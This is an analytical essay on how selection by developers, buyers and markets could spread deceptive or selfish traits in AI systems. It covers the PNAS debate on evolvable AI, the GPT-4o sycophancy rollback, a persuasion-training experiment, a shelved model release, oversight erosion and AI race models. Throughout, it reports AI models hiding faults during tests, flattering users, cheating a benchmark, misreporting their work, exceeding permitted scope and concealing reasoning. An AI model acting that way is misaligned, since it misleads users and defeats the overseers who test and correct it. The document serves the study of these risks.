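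Deception also does not require a hidden motive. The killdeer, an American bird, pretends to be injured to lead predators away from its nest. Hendrycks attributes this sort of behaviour to natural selection rather than malice. An AI could similarly have a habit that makes its work look better than it is, and if buyers can't check the work, the habit could spread without the AI wanting anything.

Boudry and Friederich concede that a domesticated AI need not be safe, because an army could breed the deadliest system it can. They agree with Hendrycks that AIs would be very dangerous if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money. They also concede that deceptive AI could cause a catastrophe without any gradual evolution, and say it would then be small consolation that natural selection was not the cause.

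### What a breeder cannot see

Volkswagen installed software that reduced its cars' emissions during US government tests and let them rise in normal driving. The government ended up rewarding cars for passing the test rather than for being clean, as it had intended. Hendrycks expects the same problem with AIs that can recognise a test. He also cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who observed that human societies have long punished aggression without eliminating it. Many aggressive people behave well when they might be caught, so punishment does not remove the tendency from the population.

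Suppose a developer has 100 AI systems, of which 80 are honest, 15 are openly selfish and 5 are selfish but behave well during tests. The developer removes all the systems that fail and replaces them with copies of the survivors, in proportion to their numbers. The openly selfish systems disappear, and the total share of selfish systems falls from 20% to 5.9%. But the share of systems that hide their selfishness rises from 5% to 5.9%, because some of the replacements are copies of them.

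The test has removed most of the selfishness, but repeating it will not remove the rest, because honest systems and those that conceal their selfishness now get the same scores. The selection term in the Price equation is therefore zero. Apart from that first small rise in concealed selfishness, a breeder who sees only test behaviour selects neither for nor against it. Concealed selfishness would need some other advantage to take over.

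Concealment might give AI systems an advantage after release. If concealed systems gain 10% more copies per round than honest ones, they will make up about 52% of the population after 30 rounds. Imperfect inspection can stop this spread. If inspectors catch and remove one concealed system in ten each round, without removing honest ones by mistake, the concealed systems' growth factor relative to honest systems falls from 1.10 to 0.99 and the trait slowly declines.

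Inspection can also select for systems that are better at hiding. Suppose inspectors catch 20% of ordinary concealed systems per round but only 2% of a better-hidden kind. Relative to honest systems, the ordinary kind shrinks by 12% per round and the better-hidden kind grows by about 8%. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics similarly. For this to happen in AI systems, concealment must vary, later systems must inherit it, and inspectors must not improve their methods in the meantime. Boudry and Friederich expect designers to respond, while Hendrycks fears that more intelligent AIs will stay ahead of them.

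These numbers are invented, so they are not evidence about whether concealed selfishness exists or how common it is. The example shows that one would have to measure how much advantage a hidden trait gives after release and how often inspectors find it.

### Evolvable AI

The dispute reached a wider scientific audience on 20 April 2026, when PNAS published *Evolvable AI*, a paper by the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. They use "evolvable AI" to mean AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They think such systems may soon emerge from current trends.

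They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment without human control. This distinction is close to the one between domesticated and feral systems.

For an ecosystem scenario, they point to Tierra, an experiment in which small computer programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, an essay on their paper, Boudry agrees that such experiments have produced selfish replicators, parasites, and parasites of parasites. This is good evidence that blind selection can produce selfishness in software as well as in animals. However, the programs ran in closed environments, and nobody selected them for usefulness.

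Müller and colleagues also worry about breeder scenarios. Farmers bred cattle for milk and maize for larger ears, traits that did not help either evade the farmer's control, but developers breed AI for cognitive ability, which might help it evade theirs. Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says in its announcement *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* that selection for intelligence will make AI systems more able and more likely to deceive people and escape control. It adds that an organism can harm a victim more intelligent than itself, as even the rabies virus does when it manipulates mammals. The two sides are close on this point, since Boudry agrees in another essay, Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), that the debate about AI risk has focused too narrowly on the threshold of human-level intelligence.

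Boudry answers the argument about intelligence with the example of chess programs. Developers have selected them for playing strength for decades, and they now easily beat the best human players but are no harder to control. In his view, a desire for dominance has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. The example does show that great ability in one field need not bring such a desire. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, and playing better does not help it influence the people who run it. Müller and colleagues worry about abilities that would help, such as persuading people or finding flaws in software, so the chess example is a weak test of their claim.

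The two sides also read the Darwin Gödel Machine differently. Müller and colleagues see it as moving towards an ecosystem scenario, because its agents also become better at modifying themselves. Boudry points out that humans chose the coding tests that determine which agents reproduce, so it is still breeding. He is right that humans were in control, but the agent that cheated its way to a perfect score shows that a breeder can control all reproduction and still reward the wrong behaviour.

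### The letters of July 2026

Boudry condensed his essay into a commentary for PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*. On 2 July 2026, the journal published *Reply to Boudry*, in which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) defended three main claims: that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, that deception gives AIs power over people, and that the danger may be near.

They call judging a system by its outward behaviour "phenotypic" evaluation, after the biological term for an organism's observable traits, as opposed to its genes. They warn that it makes rare catastrophic failures hard to test for. If a system fails disastrously in one task out of 10,000, for example, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing the fault. A tester would need about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A popular system could quickly perform a million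 tasks and fail about a hundred times.

In *What Does AI Want?*, his response to their letter, Boudry accepts that people may see only the surface of AI systems, but replies that the same was true of all breeders until recently. People bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes, which shows that a breeder can succeed without understanding how an animal works inside. But this history offers less reassurance than Boudry suggests. A dog breeder could watch an animal for years before breeding from it, and the dog did not know which behaviour the breeder was looking for. An AI developer may test a model for a few weeks and then release many copies, and the model may be able to tell when it is being tested.

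Müller and colleagues argue that deception could help AI systems gain further abilities, including the ability to replicate with inherited variation, which would turn a breeder scenario into an ecosystem scenario. Boudry thinks current language models only appear to deceive. Because they have learned from human writing, they produce deceptive text in situations where a person might lie, just as they would declare undying love in a romantic story. He argues that real deception serves the deceiver's interests. A moth with misleading wing patterns has no intentions, but its genes benefit because they spread when the trick works. He says that a released language model's future spread does not depend on how well it deceives anyone.

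This is hard to reconcile with Boudry's earlier essay, which argues that deception lowers an AI's fitness because laboratories retrain deceptive models. If laboratories retrain the models they catch, a model that deceives them successfully keeps its traits. Successful deception would then affect which traits spread, which is the kind of feedback Boudry says is missing. He is still right that a Darwinian explanation would need evidence that deceptive systems have outcompeted honest ones over many generations, which Müller and colleagues don't provide.

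To show that the danger is near, their letter cites reports that current systems have copied themselves without explicit instructions. They admit that this ability did not result from evolution, but say that it makes an ecosystem scenario possible. They also argue that, as a precaution, regulators should prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, because the possible outcomes include the collapse of human society. They add that Hendrycks and their own team have reached similar intuitions, but this is weak support because Hendrycks's argument is part of the dispute. Boudry replies that precaution can also do harm, and cites opposition to nuclear power, which he says led to many deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. But he accepts that risks of irreversible catastrophe may deserve special treatment.

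They also differ on what would happen if AI systems did go feral. Müller and colleagues warn that imperfect attempts to remove such systems would select for the ones best at surviving removal. Boudry agrees that eliminating them all would probably be very hard, but he expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AIs helping to hunt the feral ones. He also notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

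The comparison with parasites is reassuring only if feral AIs would need people, as a parasite needs its host. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research describes AIs and people as sharing resources, so an efficient replicator would sooner or later divert resources that people need to live. Competitors can drive each other extinct, and Boudry acknowledges in a footnote that early humans wiped out several large animal species. He answers that people, unlike those animals, would have benign AIs on their side that were about as capable as the feral ones, but this depends on the benign AIs staying obedient.

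### When humans and AI reproduce together

Szathmáry is known for work on major transitions in evolution, in which units that once reproduced separately became parts of a larger unit, as when single cells joined to form multicellular organisms. In the announcement of the April paper, he warned of a new major transition in which evolvable AI would replace or dominate humans.

In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey argues that an evolutionary transition could instead join humans and AI, and that it is achievable soon. A human and an AI device could become a single unit of selection if their interactions affected reproductive success and if children inherited those interactions. Human children already resemble their parents, so people would only need to copy the algorithms from the parents' devices to their children's.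 Cultural practices could impose this arrangement before either partner had evolved to depend on it.

This bears on Hendrycks's claim that AI-only groups would beat groups of AIs and humans. If an AI's algorithms could reach new devices only when its human partner had children, an algorithm that harmed its human would spread less. Selection could then favour AIs that help people, even though AIs and people are not related. Similarly, microbes that pass only from parent to offspring often become less harmful to their hosts.

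Today's AI systems do not reproduce like this. A company can update millions of devices in one night, whether or not their owners have children, so an algorithm can spread widely without benefiting its users. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Rainey and Hochberg, 2025) describes its question as more speculative than current concerns about AI safety. A merger would not necessarily be good for people. The mitochondria in human cells descend from free-living bacteria but can no longer live on their own, and humans might be the ones that lose their independence in a partnership with AI.

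### Who controls reproduction, and how well

Both sides of the PNAS exchange want to prevent AI systems from reproducing freely. Müller and colleagues recommend centralised human control over AI reproduction, which the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says must be "absolute and complete". Boudry supports banning the release of self-replicating agents. *Robot Evolution* had already suggested in 2021 that evolving physical robots should reproduce only in central facilities, where staff could limit their numbers, test each new robot and halt the whole process with a kill switch.

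Software is much harder to confine, because copying it requires no factory. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can copy and modify them. Absolute central control would therefore seem to rule out publishing the weights of any model that might become evolvable, which Boudry's narrower ban would not do.

This difference arises because the two sides see a market with many independent users differently. Müller and colleagues, as Boudry quotes them, say that when users, hobbyists and competitors all copy and modify models, the result looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". A laboratory may select for obedience, but a platform may then select for engagement, and a criminal for the ability to attack. Boudry sees many breeders at work in such a market. Many farmers and dog owners, each with their own preferences, produced the old crop varieties and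 dog breeds without a central plan. He thinks such varied preferences make it less likely that all AIs will develop the same selfish traits. A criminal who breeds AIs for attacks can do great harm, but that harm comes from the criminal's intentions.

Boudry's point about variety holds when people want different things, but not when they all neglect the same thing, as the purchasing managers neglected records. Variety also gives little protection against a dangerous lineage that can copy itself, because a single one would be enough to cause harm.

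Regulators would need to know when a group of AI systems is passing from human control to something closer to an ecosystem. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a PNAS letter of 10 July, Rana and Singh (2026) find this distinction useful but say that regulators cannot apply it without measurable thresholds. They propose adding an "evolvability risk assessment" to existing checks. It would examine a model's abilities and the whole system around it.

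Hendrycks and his critics would largely agree about the danger if AI systems were already reproducing without human control. They disagree about the present situation, in which people still decide which systems to copy but often see only part of how those systems behave. Hendrycks thinks competition and deception make human control too weak to stop selfish traits from spreading. Müller and colleagues think human control will weaken as developers select for intelligence. Boudry and Friederich think people can keep rejecting selfish systems faster than they spread, even without understanding how the systems work inside.

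## What users, customers and developers have selected for

Boudry and Friederich expect people to keep rejecting AI systems that serve them badly, but people can reject a system only for faults they notice. A user notices the tone of an answer long before finding out whether it was right. A few product releases since 2025 and one detailed experiment give some idea of whether people have rewarded AI systems for being useful or merely appearing useful.

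Two agents in the purchasing market might each handle 100 orders. The first completes 90 and accurately reports 10 failures. The second completes 85 but reports completing 98. A manager who reads only the reports will renew the second agent, even though it completed fewer orders. A manager who checks 20 of its claimed successes at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one false claim. Which agent spreads therefore depends on how many managers check the reports.

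Flattery can spread in the same way. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a pattern in which an AI model pursues human approval, for example by making its responses look preferable without improving them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The update made the model so sycophantic that OpenAI rolled it back within days. The company published two accounts of what happened, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

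OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score the model's answers. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it. The weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes how the model behaves.

The April update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

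This can happen even if the scores from each signal stay the same. In an invented example, the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the reward and user ratings for the rest, the honest answer scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. If the main signal counts for 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8.

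Before the release, OpenAI ran the new version on fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which the small number of users given the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured it.

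OpenAI released the update despite a few experts' unease, because test results were good and the trial users had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see the problem in early usage and user feedback. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It promised to block future releases over bad behaviour even when A/B tests looked good.

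A single-agent account explains the training well. OpenAI specified the reward badly, and the model learned to do what the reward favoured. This is essentially OpenAI's own explanation. The population view draws attention to the second time users' approval mattered, when OpenAI decided which version to release. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well in a test of approval, so the A/B test was a poor check on the training. A release test needs to measure something that training did not reward. A careful single-agent researcher could reach the same conclusion, so the population view adds little here beyond a reason to look at selection in training and at release together.

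In this case, people also selected against sycophancy. Users' feedback helped spread it and later helped expose it, probably because pressing a button after one pleasant answer takes less thought than judging several days of conversation. In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

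In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and OpenAI restored the old model for paying subscribers. Later that month, OpenAI claimed in a report on a joint safety exercise with Anthropic that GPT-5 was substantially less sycophantic.

Some users may have protested because they liked GPT-4o's warmth, and others because they had built their work around the model or resented losing it without warning. The protest does not establish that they missed being flattered, since OpenAI had removed the April update more than three months earlier and nobody was asking for that version. It shows that some people felt strongly, but not how many agreed with them.

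A badly specified reward could explain why a model is agreeable, but the population view helps explain what the reward can't, which is why the model stays in use after its developer has tried to replace it. GPT-4o stayed in use because people had become attached to it. Hendrycks's example of a company that keeps the AI system most entangled in its daily work involves a similar mechanism, but people's ties to GPT-4o were partly personal. If attachment regularly saves models from withdrawal, those that inspire it will make up a larger share of the models people use, whether or not they give better answers.

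### Competing for simulated audiences

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training a language model to win customers, votes or attention also makes it less honest. They had two small models with public weights, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronic products, campaign statements from political candidates' biographies, and social-media posts from news articles. Each task used 1,024 items for training and a different 1,024 for testing.

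A third model, GPT-4o-mini, played the audience of 20 imaginary people, each with a written biography. Each member read two competing messages, wrote their thoughts about them and chose one. El and Zou then trained the models in two ways. In *rejection fine-tuning*, they discarded the less popular message and trained the model to produce the one most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning behind it. In *text feedback*, they also trained the model to predict what the audience members had thought of both messages.

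To measure harm, they had another model, GPT-4o, compare each message with its source and flag five kinds of fault. They repeated this three times and averaged the results. The table shows the effect of text feedback. The win rate is how often the simulated audience preferred the trained model's message to the untrained model's, so it always starts at 50%.

| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
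|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: win rate | 50% | 50.5% | 50% | 55.9% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: win rate | 50% | 53.0% | 50% | 54.9% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media: win rate | 50% | 57.5% | 50% | 52.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
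| Social media: encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful, but every fault became more common except disinformation in Llama's social-media posts, which fell by more than a quarter. Rejection fine-tuning produced the same pattern, with slightly smaller gains in win rate on average. Some of the faults were small. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, which the product description did not mention. Another gave the death toll of a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, as 80, when the article gave it as at least 78.

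The paper's abstract overstates how closely gains and harms go together. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but Llama's sales gain came from rejection fine-tuning and its 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing came from text feedback. With rejection fine-tuning, deceptive marketing rose only 5.7%. The abstract also pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation and populism. Llama's disinformation rose 26.2%, slightly more than Qwen's, while its populism rose less.

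The percentage rises also make small changes sound large. Llama's 14.0% rise in misrepresentation amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. Even if each one turned a certain loss into a certain win, they would explain only 0.3 of Llama's 5.9-point gain. Most of the gain must have come from something else, perhaps livelier wording, unless GPT-4o missed most of the misleading pitches. That seems unlikely, because human labels matched GPT-4o's on 18 of 20 pitches checked by hand. For Qwen's social-media posts, the extra disinformation could explain at most 3.1 of the 7.5 points gained. False claims may therefore have spread largely because they appeared alongside a style that won.

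Alternatively, further training of any kind might make a small model less careful with facts, as Qwen's sales pitches suggest. Training made them barely more successful with the audience, yet misrepresentation rose from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 13. El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones, so their results cannot separate this effect from that of the audience's choices. A control model trained on messages picked at random would help separate the two, as random removal did in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market.

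Simulated audiences may not behave like real ones, so El and Zou also showed pairs of Llama's sales pitches to human raters. The raters chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the 55.9% in the simulation. This is good evidence that the trained pitches appeal to people, but it doesn't show that people would reward the false ones. The experiment covered one task, and the raters only said which description would make them more likely to buy, whereas a real customer can return the watch case and leave a bad review.

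The results also varied with the audience and the type of fault, as El and Zou acknowledge. When they replaced the biographies with simple profiles of age, sex, education, income and place, win rates rose again, and so did misrepresentation and populism. But election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. El and Zou add that real users could draw on outside knowledge and punish made-up claims. However, they expect AI agents to do more of the buying, which would make a simulated audience a fairly realistic test.

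The experiment fits the single-agent framing almost perfectly, although it is described in terms of markets. During training, the competing messages were drafts by the same model, and the reward was based only on the audience's preference when it should have included truth as well. There was no population of sellers whose market shares could grow or shrink. The population view would explain why a company might choose such a reward, because companies with more persuasive pitches may grow at the expense of honest ones. El and Zou say that the incentives favor this outcome, but they did not test it. A test would need honest and dishonest sellers in one market, returning customers, and a count of each kind of seller over time.

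### Clicks and leaderboards

Social-media engagement and thumbs-up buttons measure a reaction to a single message. Leaderboards, which rank models by test scores or people's votes, put similar pressure on developers. They can mislead buyers even when every model performs as well as it can.

A laboratory might test ten equally good versions of a model on a benchmark where chance gives scores a standard deviation of about 2 points. If it publishes only the best score, that score will be about 3 points too high on average. A rival that tests only one equally good version will look about 3 points worse on average and may lose customers. Retesting the winning version would reveal the error, but its behaviour would not explain why it had ranked first.

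If the ten versions also differ in how confident they sound, and voters like confidence, picking the winner selects for confidence, whereas luck alone does not change what models are like. Similarly, in Lo and Zhao's model, producing more variants leads a lineage to the wrong target sooner.

OpenAI evidently expects customers to compare scores, costs and the appearance of the output. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, its launch page for two models of November 2026, opens with claims of better results for less money and documents that "read less like AI". OpenAI claims that Astra beat its predecessor by 5.2 points on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. These claims do not show that customers choose on such grounds, or that the competition made the models less safe. Some of the benchmarks could even select for accuracy. In one, the model must complete legal assignments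 by finding the relevant facts in the source documents and meeting every requirement of the brief.

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI has also rejected a model that did some things better than the one already on sale. On 28 September 2026, it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026) wrote in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model had shown more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back.

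Yet the model had become better at completing complex tasks and less likely to stop early, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to let an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope. A company that selected models only for completing tasks might well have released this one.

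Cancelling the launch put OpenAI at a commercial disadvantage, since Anthropic released a new model, Sonnet 5.5, on the same day. But Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* noted that OpenAI was also under unusual pressure. OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test that summer, a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop the company from deploying new models without external safety checks. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each of these affected the decision. Boudry and Friederich would count courts and legislators among the forces that select AI systems, so their argument depends only on the fact that the model did not spread.

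A plausible single-agent explanation is again that training rewarded finishing a task more than respecting its limits. OpenAI's plan fits this explanation. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reported that the company would look for the root cause and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour.

At the population level, OpenAI ended one product but not its lineage, since it said that it would keep the underlying base model for later versions of GPT-6. Nearly two months later it released GPT-6.2 Astra, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale. But it was more likely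 to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, and it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

The release test therefore kept a model with clear faults off the market, but its successor still had a related weakness. It is unclear whether that weakness came from the shared base model, later training or something else. Thezvi infers from similar scores that OpenAI is losing ground, arguing that tests become more misleading as models improve. A developer that selects on test results can remove only the faults its tests reveal.

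### Whether buyers reward reliability

OpenAI seems to think that safety can help sell a model. On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it called the model "our most aligned model" and told customers they could delegate tasks with more confidence. The attack on Hugging Face had prompted OpenAI to build a test of whether a model would exceed its authority when faced with a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI ran this test on its own models.

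However, OpenAI also said that Astra was more likely to conceal or disguise its reasoning (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*). Customers soon feel the effects when an agent exceeds its authority, but few inspect its reasoning. Astra got better at staying within its authority but became more likely to hide its reasoning, as one would expect if buyers reward only what they can see, though one model does not establish a pattern.

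Sales figures would be better evidence, but they are hard to interpret. Bensinger wrote that Anthropic was taking market share from OpenAI among business customers, but did not say why. Businesses may have trusted Anthropic's models more, or found that they did the work better. A more useful study would compare renewal rates for products that are similar in price and ability but differ in how often they give false reports.

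Such a comparison would probably give different answers for different faults, because the buyer is not always the one harmed. A company whose agent places an unauthorised order has to pay the bill, so it has a reason to choose another agent. El and Zou point out that the harm from deceptive marketing and disinformation usually falls on the public, while the companies that deploy the systems may pay only if a court holds them liable. Those companies have much less reason to drop a model for misleading people, and may have a reason to keep it.

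## How competition wears down human oversight

Checking what AI systems do costs money, and a company that pays for it may lose business to one that does not. Oversight could therefore shrink across a whole market, even if most managers would prefer to keep it and every AI system does what its operator wants.

### From error-free work to missing reviewers

Hendrycks describes this process in a fictional story about the near future. Companies at first check their AI systems' work carefully. After months or years without a correction, they remove the checks to save money. They then give the systems vaguer goals, access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire, and companies that refuse to do the same lose ground. He also expects selfish AI systems to speed this up, but the process does not need them. It can happen in five steps:

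1. A company pays people to review an AI agent's work, which takes time and money.
2. The agent works for a long time without a serious error, so the reviews look wasteful.
3. A rival stops reviewing, cuts its prices and wins customers.
4. Other companies stop reviewing too, to keep up.
5. The reviewers leave or lose their skills, so bringing the reviews back costs more than keeping them would have.

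A long run without errors is weaker evidence than it seems that human review is unnecessary. Suppose a purchasing agent places 10,000 orders a year, and a human review costs $2 per order. One order in 50,000 contains a mistake that would cost $5 million if nobody caught it. The reviews cost $20,000 a year and prevent an average loss of $1 million a year. Yet the company has about an 82% chance of getting through its first year without such a mistake. About 55% of companies in this position would go three years without one, and those that cancelled the reviews would look well managed.

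There is some evidence that dependence on AI makes reviews hard to restore. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin on software developers learning a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading code and finding faults in it, which are skills a reviewer needs. If a company stops reviewing for a few years, it may have nobody left who can start again. If many institutions became this dependent at once, people could lose much of their influence over society, a worry known as gradual disempowerment.

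### Two firms that review AI work

Suppose two firms sell the same service, and each decides whether to have people review its AI agents' work. The table gives each firm's yearly earnings, in invented units.

| | Firm B reviews | Firm B stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A reviews** | A earns 100, B earns 100 | A earns 70, B earns 120 |
| **Firm A stops** | A earns 120, B earns 70 | A earns 90, B earns 90 |

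If B reviews, A earns 120 by stopping and 100 by reviewing. If B stops, A earns 90 by stopping and 70 by reviewing. Whatever B does, A earns more by stopping, and the same is true of B. So both stop and earn 90 each, when they could have earned 100 each by reviewing. Neither has won customers from the other, and both pay for mistakes that reviewers would have caught. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

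A penalty of 30 for stopping review makes reviewing the more profitable choice. A firm that stops alone now earns 90, less than the 100 it would earn by reviewing. If its rival has stopped, it earns 60 by stopping and 70 by reviewing. Any penalty above 20 would work if the regulator always caught the firm. With a penalty of 30, the regulator has to catch more than two-thirds of violations.

The same penalty may not bring reviews back once both firms have stopped them. Suppose each firm would have to spend 15 to hire and train new reviewers. If its rival remains unreviewed, a firm earns 55 in the first year by resuming reviews and 60 by paying the penalty. If its rival has resumed, it earns 85 by resuming and 90 by paying the penalty. A manager who looks only one year ahead will pay the penalty in both cases. A penalty of 30 could have kept the reviews in place, but restoring them would take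 a penalty of more than 35.

These results assume that a firm gains if it alone stops reviewing. If customers noticed the missing reviews and left, stopping might not benefit the firm even without a penalty. But customers might not notice, since both firms' products look the same until something goes wrong.

### A race with one winner

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) worked out how much safety rival teams would give up in a race to build the first very powerful AI. Only a year earlier, Bostrom had published *The Superintelligent Will*, which focuses on a single agent's goals.

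In their model, each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team does not care who wins if e is 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster if e is 1. When µ is small, capability makes little difference and teams gain a lot by skipping precautions.

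Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. They solved the model for three cases that differ in how much the teams know.

If no team knows any capability, including its own, all teams choose the same s. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But it has a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and its win is now riskier, which costs it ε/n on average. The gain and the loss balance when

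s = µ/(en)

or at complete safety if that number is above 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses

s = x/(en − e + 1)

again up to a limit of 1. Weaker teams therefore take more risk.

If all teams know every capability, what matters is Δ, the leader's advantage over the second team. The second team can win only by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's. This is worth doing as long as se is greater than Δ, so the leader has to cut its own safety to

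s = Δ/e

to discourage the attempt. A leader with a large advantage can afford complete safety, while two evenly matched leaders cut their safety almost to zero.

The table gives the chance of disaster that these formulas imply for a few cases.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
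| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Lowering enmity or making skill more important reduces the danger. Adding teams usually increases it, but can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With enmity (e) at 0.5 and the importance of skill (µ) at 4, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

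In every case compared, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', though real teams can hardly choose not to know. If teams already know their own capabilities, sharing that information makes the race safer when enmity is low and skill matters little, but more dangerous when either is higher. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can keep rivals from building the trust they need to reach an agreement. They suggest encouraging teams to merge and steering research towards methods that give little reward for taking risks.

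By this reasoning, a public leaderboard could do harm by showing laboratories how close their rivals are. The argument does not extend to information about safety, because the model includes no customers or regulators who could act on that information. In the two-firm example, a regulator must know which firm has stopped reviewing before it can impose a fine.

The model also simplifies the race by having each team choose its safety level only once and giving the winner everything. Gradual erosion appears only as a suggestion that, in a race that lasts some time, each team might repeatedly cut its safety a little in response to the others until they reach the equilibrium.

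### A race among imitators

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled a population of companies that copy whichever competitors are doing well. The model is evolutionary because strategies spread when they earn more, and no company has to work out its best choice.

Pairs of players race through W rounds of development. A safe player loses c in each round. An unsafe player avoids that loss and works s times as fast (s now stands for speed). Each round, the two divide a benefit b in proportion to their speed, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize B. An unsafe player loses everything with probability p<sub>r</sub>. Inspectors may also catch it in any round, with probability p<sub>fo</sub>, and it then earns nothing for that round.

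Players sometimes compare themselves with others. A player with payoff f<sub>A</sub> copies one with payoff f<sub>B</sub> with probability

1/(1 + e<sup>−β(f<sub>B</sub> − f<sub>A</sub>)</sup>)

where e is the usual mathematical constant and β determines how strongly payoffs affect the choice. Some players are always safe and some always unsafe. Others start safe and then copy their opponent's previous move.

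When the prize is large and close, it matters far more than the benefits of each round. Players then do better on average if all are safe, provided that

p<sub>r</sub> > 1 − 1/s

but safe behaviour tends to spread only if

p<sub>r</sub> > 1 − 1/(3s)

If unsafe players are 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are about 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where everyone would be better off if all players acted safely, but unsafe behaviour takes over.

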